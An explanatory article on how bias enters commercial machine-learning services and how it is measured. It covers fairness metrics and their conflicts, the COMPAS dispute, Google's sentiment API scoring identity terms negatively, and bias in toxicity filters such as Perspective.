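# Bias in commercial machine-learning services: where it comes from, what forms it takes and how it is found

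## How bias enters a commercial service and how it is measured

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Some companies sell this as a service. A customer's software sends a comment, a photograph or a job application to the provider's model through an interface called an API, and gets back a score or an answer. Other companies run models inside their own products, to decide which advertisement a person sees or which streets get same-day delivery. A deployed service is a system of either kind that customers or the public rely on, as opposed to a research model.

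A commercial machine-learning service is biased when it systematically treats some groups of people differently from others, or errs more often on them, in ways its stated purpose does not justify. The company need not intend the difference or know about it. These are mostly protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or religion, on which the law restricts discrimination. Other fields use "bias" in other senses, and Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call the term heavily overloaded and keep it mainly because earlier work had used it. They divide the making of a model into stages and examine what can go wrong at each.

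### From the choice of problem to the decision

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a laboratory technician, and the employer's software sends her résumé to a vendor's hiring model, which returns a score of 0.62. The employer interviews people who score above 0.7, so she hears nothing more. The vendor and the employer made most of the choices behind that result before she applied.

No model can predict "a good technician" directly, so the vendor first had to choose something measurable to predict instead, such as a manager's rating or how long a past employee stayed in the job. The quantity that a developer trains a model to predict is its target variable, and it is usually a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. A model trained to predict length of stay will give lower scores to any group whose members left early for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a hostile manager. A model's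 inputs can also be proxies, as when a postcode stands in for race even though the model never receives anyone's race.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, put great weight on the early choice of objective. Their example is a health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness and so was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that an audit that starts after an institution has fixed the objective may certify an unequal policy. Suresh and Guttag's scheme is weaker on this point because it begins with data collection and treats a badly chosen target as one kind of measurement error, so the decision to build the system at all has no stage of its own.

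Next the vendor gathered training data, the past examples from which the model derives its rule. Complete and correct data can still do harm because the world it describes was unequal, a problem Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. If a laboratory hired few women for thirty years, its files will associate technicians with men even if they are accurate. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and that software derives from large amounts of news and web text. In these embeddings, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men, and chatbots and translation systems built on them can reproduce the association.

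Representation bias arises when the training data covers some groups poorly. A model trained on people in Boston may do badly on people in Indianapolis. Even in a perfectly drawn sample, a group may be small, as pregnant people are among adults under 40, which leaves the model little to learn from. The records may also cover only some of the people concerned, as when doctors test only patients who seem seriously ill. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. About 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them was markedly worse at recognising some subjects, such as a bridegroom, when the picture came from Pakistan or India. Commercial services are particularly prone to differences between the training population and the people they are used on, since a vendor often trains one model and sells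 it to many customers whose applicants or patients were not in the training data.

Each training example has a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Suresh and Guttag show how labels can introduce bias with an example of two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. The other builds a model to rate applicants for technician jobs, using people's ratings of earlier candidates, and finds that it favours men. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the raters had underrated women and the new examples have the same biased ratings. This is measurement bias, which also arises when one group is watched more closely than another. For example, if supervisors check one factory site more often, they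 will find more mistakes there even if the work is no worse.

A model can add to differences already in its data. Aggregation bias arises when a developer fits a single rule to groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers who studied tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them, and found that phrases a general language tool might classify as aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias comes from the objective the developer sets. If the objective is to maximise average accuracy, a small improvement on a large group counts for more than a big improvement on a tiny group. Making a model more compact can widen the gap, because a model with limited capacity retains patterns from frequent cases and loses those from rare ones. Vendors have a reason to want small models, because they are cheaper to run.

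Testing should catch some of this before sale, but only if the test data resemble the people customers will use the service on. Suresh and Guttag point to two common collections of face images in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures. A system that failed on every one of those women could still be more than 95% accurate on the second collection.

The next step after testing is to set the decision threshold, the score above which a service or its customer acts, such as the employer's 0.7. Lowering the threshold lets through more good applicants and more poor ones, and the size of each increase may differ between groups because their scores may cluster at different points on the scale. When a service is rented through an API, the vendor may supply the score and leave the customer to set the threshold, often without the data needed to see how it affects each group.

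The customer may also use the score for a purpose it was not built for. Suresh and Guttag call the resulting harm deployment bias. In their example, court officials have used scores meant to predict future crime to help decide the length of sentences. Even when a score is used as intended, a person usually makes the final decision, and that person may defer to the score too readily or consider it only when it confirms a prior opinion. Testing the model alone will not reveal these problems.

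Finally, the decision affects the data used to train the next version of the screener. The employer learns how well its hires perform but nothing about the applicants it turned away, so the new data contains no evidence that the rejected woman would have been good at the job. Online services update faster. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) describes how clicks and likes change an algorithm's parameters as it runs, which lets an initial skew grow.

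That paper also revives an older and simpler division, which Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed in 1996 for computer systems in general. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. In the screener, the laboratory's hiring history and the raters' low marks for women are pre-existing bias. The single rule for everyone and the averaged objective are technical bias. The feedback and the employer's misuse of the score are emergent bias. The older scheme is a useful reminder to people who inspect only the data that two other sources of bias lie outside it.

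Suresh and Guttag's stages are more useful to someone who has to repair a service, because each fault has a different remedy. Collecting more data can help with poor coverage, while faulty labels require a different way of measuring. If a rule fits one group badly, the service needs a model that can treat the groups' data differently. A developer who insists that predictions ignore group membership rules this out. For deployment bias, the remedy may be to change how the screen displays the model's uncertainty, or not to deploy the system.

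### The forms of harm

Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction between allocative harm, where a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harm, where it stigmatises or stereotypes a group. They say allocative harm gets most of the attention, partly because people can measure it. Two categories are too few for commercial services, and four are easier to work with.

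One form of bias is a service that everyone can use but that gives wrong answers more often to some groups, like the heart-attack model that missed more cases in women. Another is the loss of opportunities, when members of a group are less likely to get an interview or a loan, or never see the advertisement for a job. A third is demeaning labels. A service may give a sentence a negative score merely because it contains an identity term, a word that names a group of people, such as "gay", "Jewish" or "Black". This is harmful even if nobody loses a job or a loan. Finally, a company may give a group worse service or none, with longer waits, higher prices or a delivery zone that stops at the edge of a neighbourhood.

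These forms of bias overlap. A wrong answer, for example, becomes a lost opportunity as soon as a customer acts on it. They still deserve separate names, because evidence for one may be useless for another. An investigator has to know the right answers to show worse accuracy, but can show lost opportunities just by counting who got what. A single pair of sentences can reveal a demeaning label. A map may show a gap in service even where the model made no error, because a company can correctly predict low profits in a district and leave it out for that reason.

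### Error rates, selection rate and impact ratio

Suppose the hiring screener scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and that 50 of the applicants in group A and 20 in group B would do the job well. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The numbers are invented. The table shows two possible versions of the screener for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, version 1: same error rates as A | Group B, version 2: a recommendation means the same as in A |
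|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, recommended | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Qualified, not recommended | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Unqualified, recommended | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Unqualified, not recommended | 45 | 72 | 78 |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% | 2 of 80 = 2.5% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% | 18% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 24/45 = 0.53 | 18/45 = 0.40 |
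| Qualified among those recommended | 40 of 45 = 89% | 16 of 24 = 67% | 16 of 18 = 89% |

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses, here the qualified applicants it fails to recommend. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags, here the unqualified applicants it recommends. The denominator of the false positive rate is all the unqualified applicants, so a rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the recommendations are wrong, although people often read it that way. In version 1, a third of group B's recommendations are wrong.

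A recommendation benefits an applicant, but in many services a positive result harms the person being judged. When a filter marks a comment as abusive or a court's score marks a defendant as dangerous, a false positive wrongs that person.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. An investigator can compute both without knowing who was qualified, which makes them easy to calculate but limits what they can establish. In version 1 the ratio is only 0.53, although the screener has the same error rates in both groups. Conversely, a vendor could pick 45 people from group B at random and report a ratio of 1.0, even though on average 36 of them would be unqualified. The result also depends on which applicants are counted. A ratio can be high across all of a vendor's customers but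 low at single employers, which is a reason to test job by job.

Under the four-fifths rule in US guidance, federal agencies generally regarded a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). US law distinguishes unequal treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait, from unequal effect, or disparate impact, in which a practice burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to enforce the prohibitions on unequal effect, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

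On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, voted 2–1 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. Before the vote, the National Law Review quoted the EEOC's statement that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Auditors can still use 0.8 as a convention, but the EEOC no longer backs it.

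### Why the measures conflict

In both groups, version 1 of the screener recommends 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people. But 89% of the people it recommends from group A are qualified, compared with 67% of those from group B. An employer who follows up the recommendations will therefore have a reason to trust group B's less.

Suppose that in version 2 the vendor tightens the screener for group B, without losing any qualified applicants, until recommendations succeed equally often in both groups. An unqualified member of group A is now four times as likely to be recommended as an unqualified member of group B.

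No further adjustment can give the two groups both the same false positive rate and equally reliable recommendations. To keep the false positive rate in group B at 10%, the screener must recommend 8 of the 80 unqualified applicants. For recommendations to be as reliable as in group A, only one in nine can be a mistake, so there must be 72 recommendations in all. The other 64 would have to go to qualified people, but group B has only 20.

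Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Write p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the two error rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive results that are correct. Out of every person scored, the fraction rightly recommended is p × (1 − FNR) and the fraction wrongly recommended is (1 − p) × FPR. The second divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives

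FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ between them. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rate in version 2 is 10% for group A and 2.5% for group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the screener's recommendations are never wrong.

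The formula settled part of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score made by Northpointe that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, a property known as predictive parity. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that, given this difference, a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Critics had objected that ProPublica counted scores above 4 on the ten-point scale as high risk and should have set the cutoff at 7, but the imbalance in error rates was significant at that cutoff too.

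Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions. First, scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out positive, whichever group they belong to. Second, the people who are truly positive should have the same average score in each group. Third, so should the people who are truly negative. The paper proves that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and can nearly satisfy them only if one of those is nearly true. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a human recruiter's scores as well as a model's.

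In a dispute over a commercial service, the company and its critics can therefore each cite a correct figure. Which figure should count depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake, and mathematics cannot settle that. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

Companies can also rely too heavily on the theorems. The formula uses recorded base rates. If the screener's vendor learned who was "qualified" from managers who underrate group B, the figure of 20 is itself biased, and a proof that starts from it has the same fault. Suresh and Guttag raise this problem about COMPAS, which uses arrests as a proxy for crime although police watch some communities more closely than others. The theorems also don't justify avoidable error. Records of women's heart attacks improved the hospital's model for women, and no trade-off prevented this. If a text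 filter changes its score when a user replaces "Christian" with "Jewish" in a sentence that is harmless either way, there is no difference in base rates to explain the change.

### What an auditor can see

How much an investigator can establish depends on access. Many audits are black-box audits, in which the tester sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs without seeing the model or its training data. *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026) quotes Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who defines an audit as probing a system "without direct access to the internals". The simplest design is the substitution test, which replaces only the identity term or name in an input and measures how the output changes. Anyone who can pay for an API can run one. Error rates are harder to measure because the tester needs inputs whose right answers are already known,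 such as photographs of people whose identity is certain. The tester also has to guess what real customers send and where they set their thresholds.

An auditor with the company's records can study real people instead of made-up inputs. Applications, scores and decisions are enough to calculate selection rates and impact ratios, provided that someone recorded each person's group or can infer it. But an employer rarely learns what became of the people it rejected, so the table's row for qualified applicants who weren't recommended is usually blank, and the auditor can't calculate a false negative rate without it. The company also generally decides which records to hand over.

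An auditor with access to the model, its training data and its documentation can identify the target variable, inspect the labels, and retrain the model on a different target to see who would gain. This is the surest way to trace a difference to its source, but it normally requires the company's consent or a legal order. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies to secure such access in advance by requiring documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing in their contracts with vendors. They also want auditors to ask who chose the objective and what alternatives that person considered, which a model file will not show.

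## Google's sentiment service and the words "gay" and "Jew"

In July 2016 Google opened a public trial of its Cloud Natural Language API, which analyses text that customers send to it. Its sentiment analysis function estimates the tone of a text on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Google suggested that companies use it to learn what people on social media thought of their products, or to make sense of call-centre conversations.

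In October 2017 Andrew Thompson, a writer for the technology news site Motherboard, was trying the service for a project when some of the scores struck him as odd. He began typing in short sentences about religion. Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported that "I'm Christian" scored positive and "I'm a Sikh" more positive, but "I'm a Jew" scored slightly negative. Statements about being homosexual or being a gay black woman also scored negative, while a statement about being a dog scored neutral.

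Other outlets repeated the test and got slightly different numbers. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) explains that Motherboard had used a fuller version of the service than the free demonstration page. The scores in Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) come from that free page, and Engadget's seem to as well. PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017) printed screenshots of publicly accessible results.

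| Text | Mashable | PinkNews | Engadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm straight" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "I'm a homosexual" | −0.5 | | |
| "I'm homosexual" | | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| "I'm gay" | | | −0.2 |
| "I'm queer" | −0.1 | | |
| "gay people" | | −0.2 | |
| "gay men", "gay women", "gay bar" | | −0.1 | |
| "I'm a jew" | −0.1, later −0.2 | | |
| "I'm black" | −0.1, later 0.0 | | |

Differences between versions of the service explain only part of the disagreement. Mashable typed "I'm a homosexual" where the other two typed "I'm homosexual", and the service was also changing that week. Shortly after Motherboard's story appeared, Mashable found that "I'm black" had risen to neutral while "I'm a jew" had dropped further. The disagreements are small, at most 0.1 for the same or nearly the same sentence. All four outlets got a negative score for a plain statement that the speaker is homosexual, and Mashable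 got a neutral 0.0 for "White power".

A Google spokesperson told Motherboard that the company's efforts to avoid bias sometimes fall short, and said, "This is an example of one of those times, and we are sorry." The company promised to correct the specific case and to work on its models more broadly. It declined to explain how it had trained the service.

The AI Incident Database, a public register of failures involving AI, lists the case as an intangible harm and records no tangible one. It is an example of what the previous section called a demeaning label. Nobody has shown that a Google customer acted on one of these scores, but one easily could have. For example, a hotel that used the service to identify unhappy guests might have misread a review because the writer mentioned being gay.

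### How a neutral word gets a negative score

Google did not publish its method, so the best way to see the mechanism is to look at a model that anyone can rebuild. A few months before the Motherboard story, Robyn Speer, who works on the general-knowledge database ConceptNet, built a sentiment model from popular free components, making the most ordinary choice at every step. She published the code in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*.

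She began with GloVe, a set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. GloVe has a list of 300 numbers for each of about 1.9 million words. A program computed them from a huge crawl of web pages, using only which words appear near which others, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers. If web pages mention a nationality mostly in stories about crime, the numbers for that nationality will become more similar to those for words about crime.

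Speer then needed examples of sentiment, and took a standard list of English words that researchers had sorted into positive and negative. She trained a classifier on 90% of them. The classifier learns one weight for each of the 300 numbers, and scores a word by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₃₀₀v₃₀₀ + b

Here the v's are the word's numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the word is positive, so zero means even odds. The classifier correctly labelled 95% of the words that Speer had held back, which made up 10% of the list.

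The problem is that the formula scores any word that has 300 numbers, including names and nationalities, which aren't on the list. Their scores depend entirely on which listed words they resemble, and therefore on the tone of the pages where people use them. When Speer added 800 examples of neutral words, the results hardly changed.

She scored each sentence by averaging the scores of its words. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" scored 1.41, and with "Mexican" it scored 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. Those two sentences differ in only one of their four words, so the scores of the names themselves must differ by four times the 2.7 gap between the sentences, or about 10.8. That is roughly the distance between "world-famous" and "fragile" in the same model.

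A developer can also train on whole texts, such as film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. Motherboard describes this as the usual procedure. An identity term then gets a low score if it occurs in more of the negative texts than the positive ones, whatever the embeddings contain. Both routes can operate together, and an outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell their effects apart.

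Motherboard's explanation for "Jew" fits either route. In 2006, researchers who looked into why a Google search for the word ranked an antisemitic site first found that hate sites tended to write "Jew", while news sites and reference works tended to write "Jewish". In web text used to train a model, the noun would therefore appear in more negative contexts than the adjective. As an explanation of how Google's service behaved, this is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

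### The substitution test

Thompson's experiment was an informal version of the substitution test, which the previous section described in a sentence. To do it properly, the tester writes a template, which is a sentence with a gap, such as "I talked to my ___ neighbour yesterday". The tester fills the gap with one identity term, then with another, and subtracts the scores. If s is the service's score, t a template, and a and b the two terms, the difference for one template is

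d(t) = s(t with a) − s(t with b)

and the average over n templates is

D = [d(t₁) + d(t₂) + … + d(tₙ)] / n.

PinkNews's scores for the template "I'm ___" were −0.4 with "homosexual" and 0.1 with "straight", so "homosexual" scored 0.5 lower, a quarter of the whole scale. One template proves little, because the phrasing itself can affect the score. A difference that persists across many templates is hard to attribute to anything except the term.

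Subtracting one score from the other is meaningful only if the two sentences are identical except for the term being tested. Thompson's best-known comparison doesn't quite meet this condition, because "I'm a Jew" has an article that "I'm Christian" lacks. "I'm a Jew" and "I'm a Sikh" do meet it, and the gap between their scores was wider.

The correct answer must also be the same for both sentences. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) swapped politicians' names in news sentences and had to exclude any sentence that a new name would make false, such as one where the name follows "US President". Some terms have no true counterpart. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test pairs, and it turned a "Sunday school teacher" into a "Friday school teacher" for the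 Muslim version, although as far as they know no such school exists. It also used "straight" in the wrong sense, in a sentence about a boy who went straight to the basketball court. Almost nobody would write a sentence that pointlessly mentions that a volleyball player is straight, so a model's reaction to one is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### The 2018 test of 219 systems

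*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) was the first large application of the method. Fifty teams had entered a research contest to rate the emotion in tweets, submitting 219 sets of results. The organisers gave them a second set of sentences to score and revealed its purpose only afterwards, so no team could tune its system to pass. Although the systems were not deployed services, the teams built them from the same kinds of parts that Speer used.

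The second set had 8,640 sentences made from eleven templates. Seven contained an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", and four were neutral, as in "I saw ___ in the market". Pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter", or first names common among African Americans and among European Americans, filled the blank. Each of the seven emotion templates was used with twenty emotion words, which made 144 sentence frames when combined with the four neutral templates. Each frame allowed eleven gender comparisons, or 1,584 in all, and one race comparison, between the average scores for the two lists of names.

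For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested whether the average difference could be due to chance, using a very strict threshold because they were running 438 tests. Between 75% and 86% of submissions, depending on the task, consistently scored one gender higher. Race differences were even more common. Of the 36 submissions that rated how positive a sentence was, 29 gave higher scores to European American names, 4 gave higher scores to African American names and 3 showed no significant difference. On anger, fear and sadness, most submissions gave higher scores to African American names.

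The differences were mostly small. In submissions with a significant difference, the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although single pairs differed by as much as 0.34. Whether 0.03 matters depends on how a customer uses the score. It would not be noticeable in a monthly average of opinion about a brand, but if a company acts on every message below a fixed threshold, it could change the outcome for messages that score close to it.

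A submission could pass even if its scores changed with gender. In the anger ratings, scores from submissions with no significant gender difference still shifted by about 0.04 when the gender changed, more than twice as much as scores from many submissions that failed. The shifts were upward about as often as downward, so they averaged near zero. Most of these submissions also performed poorly in the contest itself. D can therefore hide erratic behaviour, and a tester should also report the size of the individual differences.

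Kiritchenko and Mohammad also ran a simple model trained only on the contest's labelled tweets, without embeddings. It showed small differences too, so some of the bias was in those tweets. But its race differences varied by less than 0.002, while those of some submissions varied by up to 0.15. This suggests that much of the race bias came from the outside resources that teams added, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace it for any one system. They did not test for bias involving religion or sexual orientation.

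### The defence that a model reflects how people write

Engadget's account of the Google case includes a common defence, that the service was "simply repeating the sentiments" in text that humans had written. This is largely right about the cause, and some people see value in such repetition. Loukides (2018) suggests in *What we learn from AI's biases* that bad AI may be a good tool for understanding how to become better people. A historian of prejudice, for example, could use a low score for "Mexican" as evidence of prejudice in the source text.

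Google's customers, however, were paying to find out what the writer of a particular sentence felt. A person who writes "I'm gay" has expressed no negative feeling, so a score of −0.2 is wrong for that purpose, even though other people on the web use the word with hostility.

The defence also implies that a less prejudiced model must be less accurate. Speer checked this by swapping the embeddings and keeping everything else the same. She scored names from four ethnic groups and computed F, the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them, which is lower when there is less bias.

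| Embeddings | Accuracy on held-back words | F |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, from Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch, adjusted to reduce prejudice | 97.5% | 3.8 |

The adjusted embeddings were both fairer and more accurate. Speer was testing her own product, and she stresses that a smaller bias remained. Embeddings trained on news text did worse than those trained on the open web, so respectable sources are not enough to prevent bias. Other repairs do reduce accuracy. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Sentiment Detection using Multiple Black Box Models* (2022) combined the scores of Google's, Amazon's and IBM's services in several ways. The combination with the least gender bias matched human ratings less closely than Google's service alone.

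Sentiment scores that reflect attitudes on the web rather than the writer's opinion are especially damaging when researchers use them to study prejudice. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) is a large collection of posts about social groups, which its makers scored with three sentiment models because any single one carries biases from its training material. They checked the scores' validity by testing whether posts about gay, Black or fat people scored as more negative than posts about straight, white or thin people. A model that scores the word "gay" as negative would pass that check even if every post were friendly. Using three models helps only to the extent that they do not share this bias.

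### What correcting single words repairs

Google promised to correct "this specific case", which a company can do quickly by setting the score of a chosen word to zero. This has some value because it spares people who use that word about themselves the insult of a negative score. Speer also lists a hand-made table of exceptions among the possible repairs, partly because whoever compiles it has to look at what the model is doing.

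The association is spread across all 300 numbers that represent each related word. Correcting "gay" therefore doesn't correct "queer", "lesbian", related names and neighbourhoods, or words that come into use later. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Motherboard that the bias is easy to get around in any individual problem but very difficult to get around systematically. After the story, one sentence's score improved while another's got worse, which is consistent with his view. Retesting only the sentences from the newspapers would test only the patch, so a follow-up audit needs terms and templates that the company has not seen.

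Speer also suggests a broader fix, using a separate model to decide whether a word should carry sentiment at all and to exclude names and words for groups of people. A developer could instead count only the words on a fixed list, which removes the inferred associations but misses every opinion expressed in other words.

### Sentiment models in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a retest of the 2017 sentences on Google's service in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether "I'm a Jew" still scores below zero there. The 2022 comparison of the three commercial services found that all of them gave significantly different scores when the genders of a perpetrator and a victim were swapped, with an average gap of between 0.05 and 0.06 on the scale from −1 to +1. Five years earlier, Motherboard had found that Google's service reliably scored gender as neutral, but it had used much simpler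 sentences.

Recent evidence on identity terms comes mainly from models that developers download and put into their own products. Kardkovács and colleagues tested fourteen popular ones. A model failed if changing the group named in a sentence changed the label or moved the score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the models failed 17% of the time on sentences about sexual orientation, and 17% of the time on sentences about religion. The best model failed on 6% of the orientation cases and the worst on 45%. Three small language models, of the general-purpose kind used in chatbots, failed on between 10% and 22%.

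These rates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers removed hundreds of bad pairs by hand, but one of the failures they print compares a blind student making "tactile" paintings with an autistic student making "vibrant" ones, and the change of adjective could also affect the score. A failure also shows only that two groups got different results, not which group got the worse result. Even if the true rates were half as high, the 2017 problem would still be common in free models.

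Larger language models have replaced purpose-built sentiment models in many uses, and tests of them for bias have had mixed results. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) found that changing gender could alter the sentiment label from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but changing "dress" to "Indian dress" did not. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences. All four rated emotions as marginally more intense when the person was female, but the direction of the difference by race varied between models. For hate-speech detection, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) swapped the identities in text given to four language models and found high accuracy and few differences between groups.

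Elbouanani and colleagues put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences, in six languages, and asked seven language models to label the sentiment towards the person named. Subtracting one name's result from another's is impractical with so many names, so they measured how mixed the labels for each sentence were by computing their entropy, which is zero if every name gets the same label. No model reached zero in any language. Centre-left and centrist politicians tended to get better labels than far-right ones for identical sentences. The larger models were more accurate overall but showed this political pattern more strongly.

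The researchers then replaced the real names with invented ones before asking for a label. The labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, though some inconsistency remained. A developer could mask identity terms in the same way, so that the model receives the same sentence for "I'm gay" and "I'm straight". But masking would also hide which group a sentence is about, and a customer may need to know whom the writer is attacking.

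## Toxicity and hate-speech filters sold to websites

A high score from a content filter can get someone's comment removed, whereas a low sentiment score may go unnoticed. Websites use these filters because they receive more comments than their staff can read. The best known is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. In 2021 it processed 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's cloud business run competing services.

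David Hartmann of the Technical University of Berlin led two large studies of these filters. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective.

### From a comment to a decision

When a reader posts a comment, the site's software sends the text to the filter and gets back a score for each category. Perspective has six main categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Google's cloud service has sixteen, and some are topics rather than offences, such as "Religion & belief" and "Health". A customer who acted on the highest score, whatever its category, could take down harmless posts about a church or a hospital.

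The customer sets the decision threshold and chooses what happens to comments above it. A site can delete them all, hold them for a moderator, or have a person review only comments that score close to the threshold. Jigsaw discourages full automation, but a small site with no moderators may have little alternative.

Scores are easy to misread. A comment that scores 0.9 for toxicity is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.7, since the number expresses the model's confidence and not the severity of the remark. Nor is it the probability that a comment on a particular site is toxic. According to the review by Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection, or odds of 7 to 3. On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9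 instead of even, so the odds for a comment with this score are

7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27,

which is a chance of about 21%. Four out of five comments with that score would be harmless.

Moderation researchers speak of over-moderation when a filter flags legitimate speech and of under-moderation when it lets abuse through.

### Jigsaw's false flags on identity terms

Early versions of Jigsaw's model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper by the company's own researchers, traced the false flags to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

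The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58, or 58%.

The same calculation for "heterosexual" gives about 6%. A model that treated "gay" as a sign of abuse would therefore have been right more often than not on its training comments, and it had few harmless examples of the word to learn from.

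To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the average. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. They didn't have to label the new passages, because encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive. When they checked 1,000 of the passages, 99.5% were harmless.

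To measure the result, they generated 77,000 sentences from templates. Half were toxic, such as "I hate all ___", and half were harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". For each identity term t they calculated a false positive rate, FPRₜ, and added up the distances from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

This total is zero if the model wrongly flags sentences about each group equally often. It fell by 29% after the researchers added the chosen passages. It rose by 5% in a comparison model trained with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement. The model trained with the chosen passages ranked ordinary comments about as well as before.

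The remedy reduced the differences without removing them, and it depended on a hand-made list of 51 terms. Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. In 2019, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues introduced further measures and a large test set of real comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The data came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw released about two million of the platform's comments, annotated for toxicity and mentions of identities, and ran a public competition using them.

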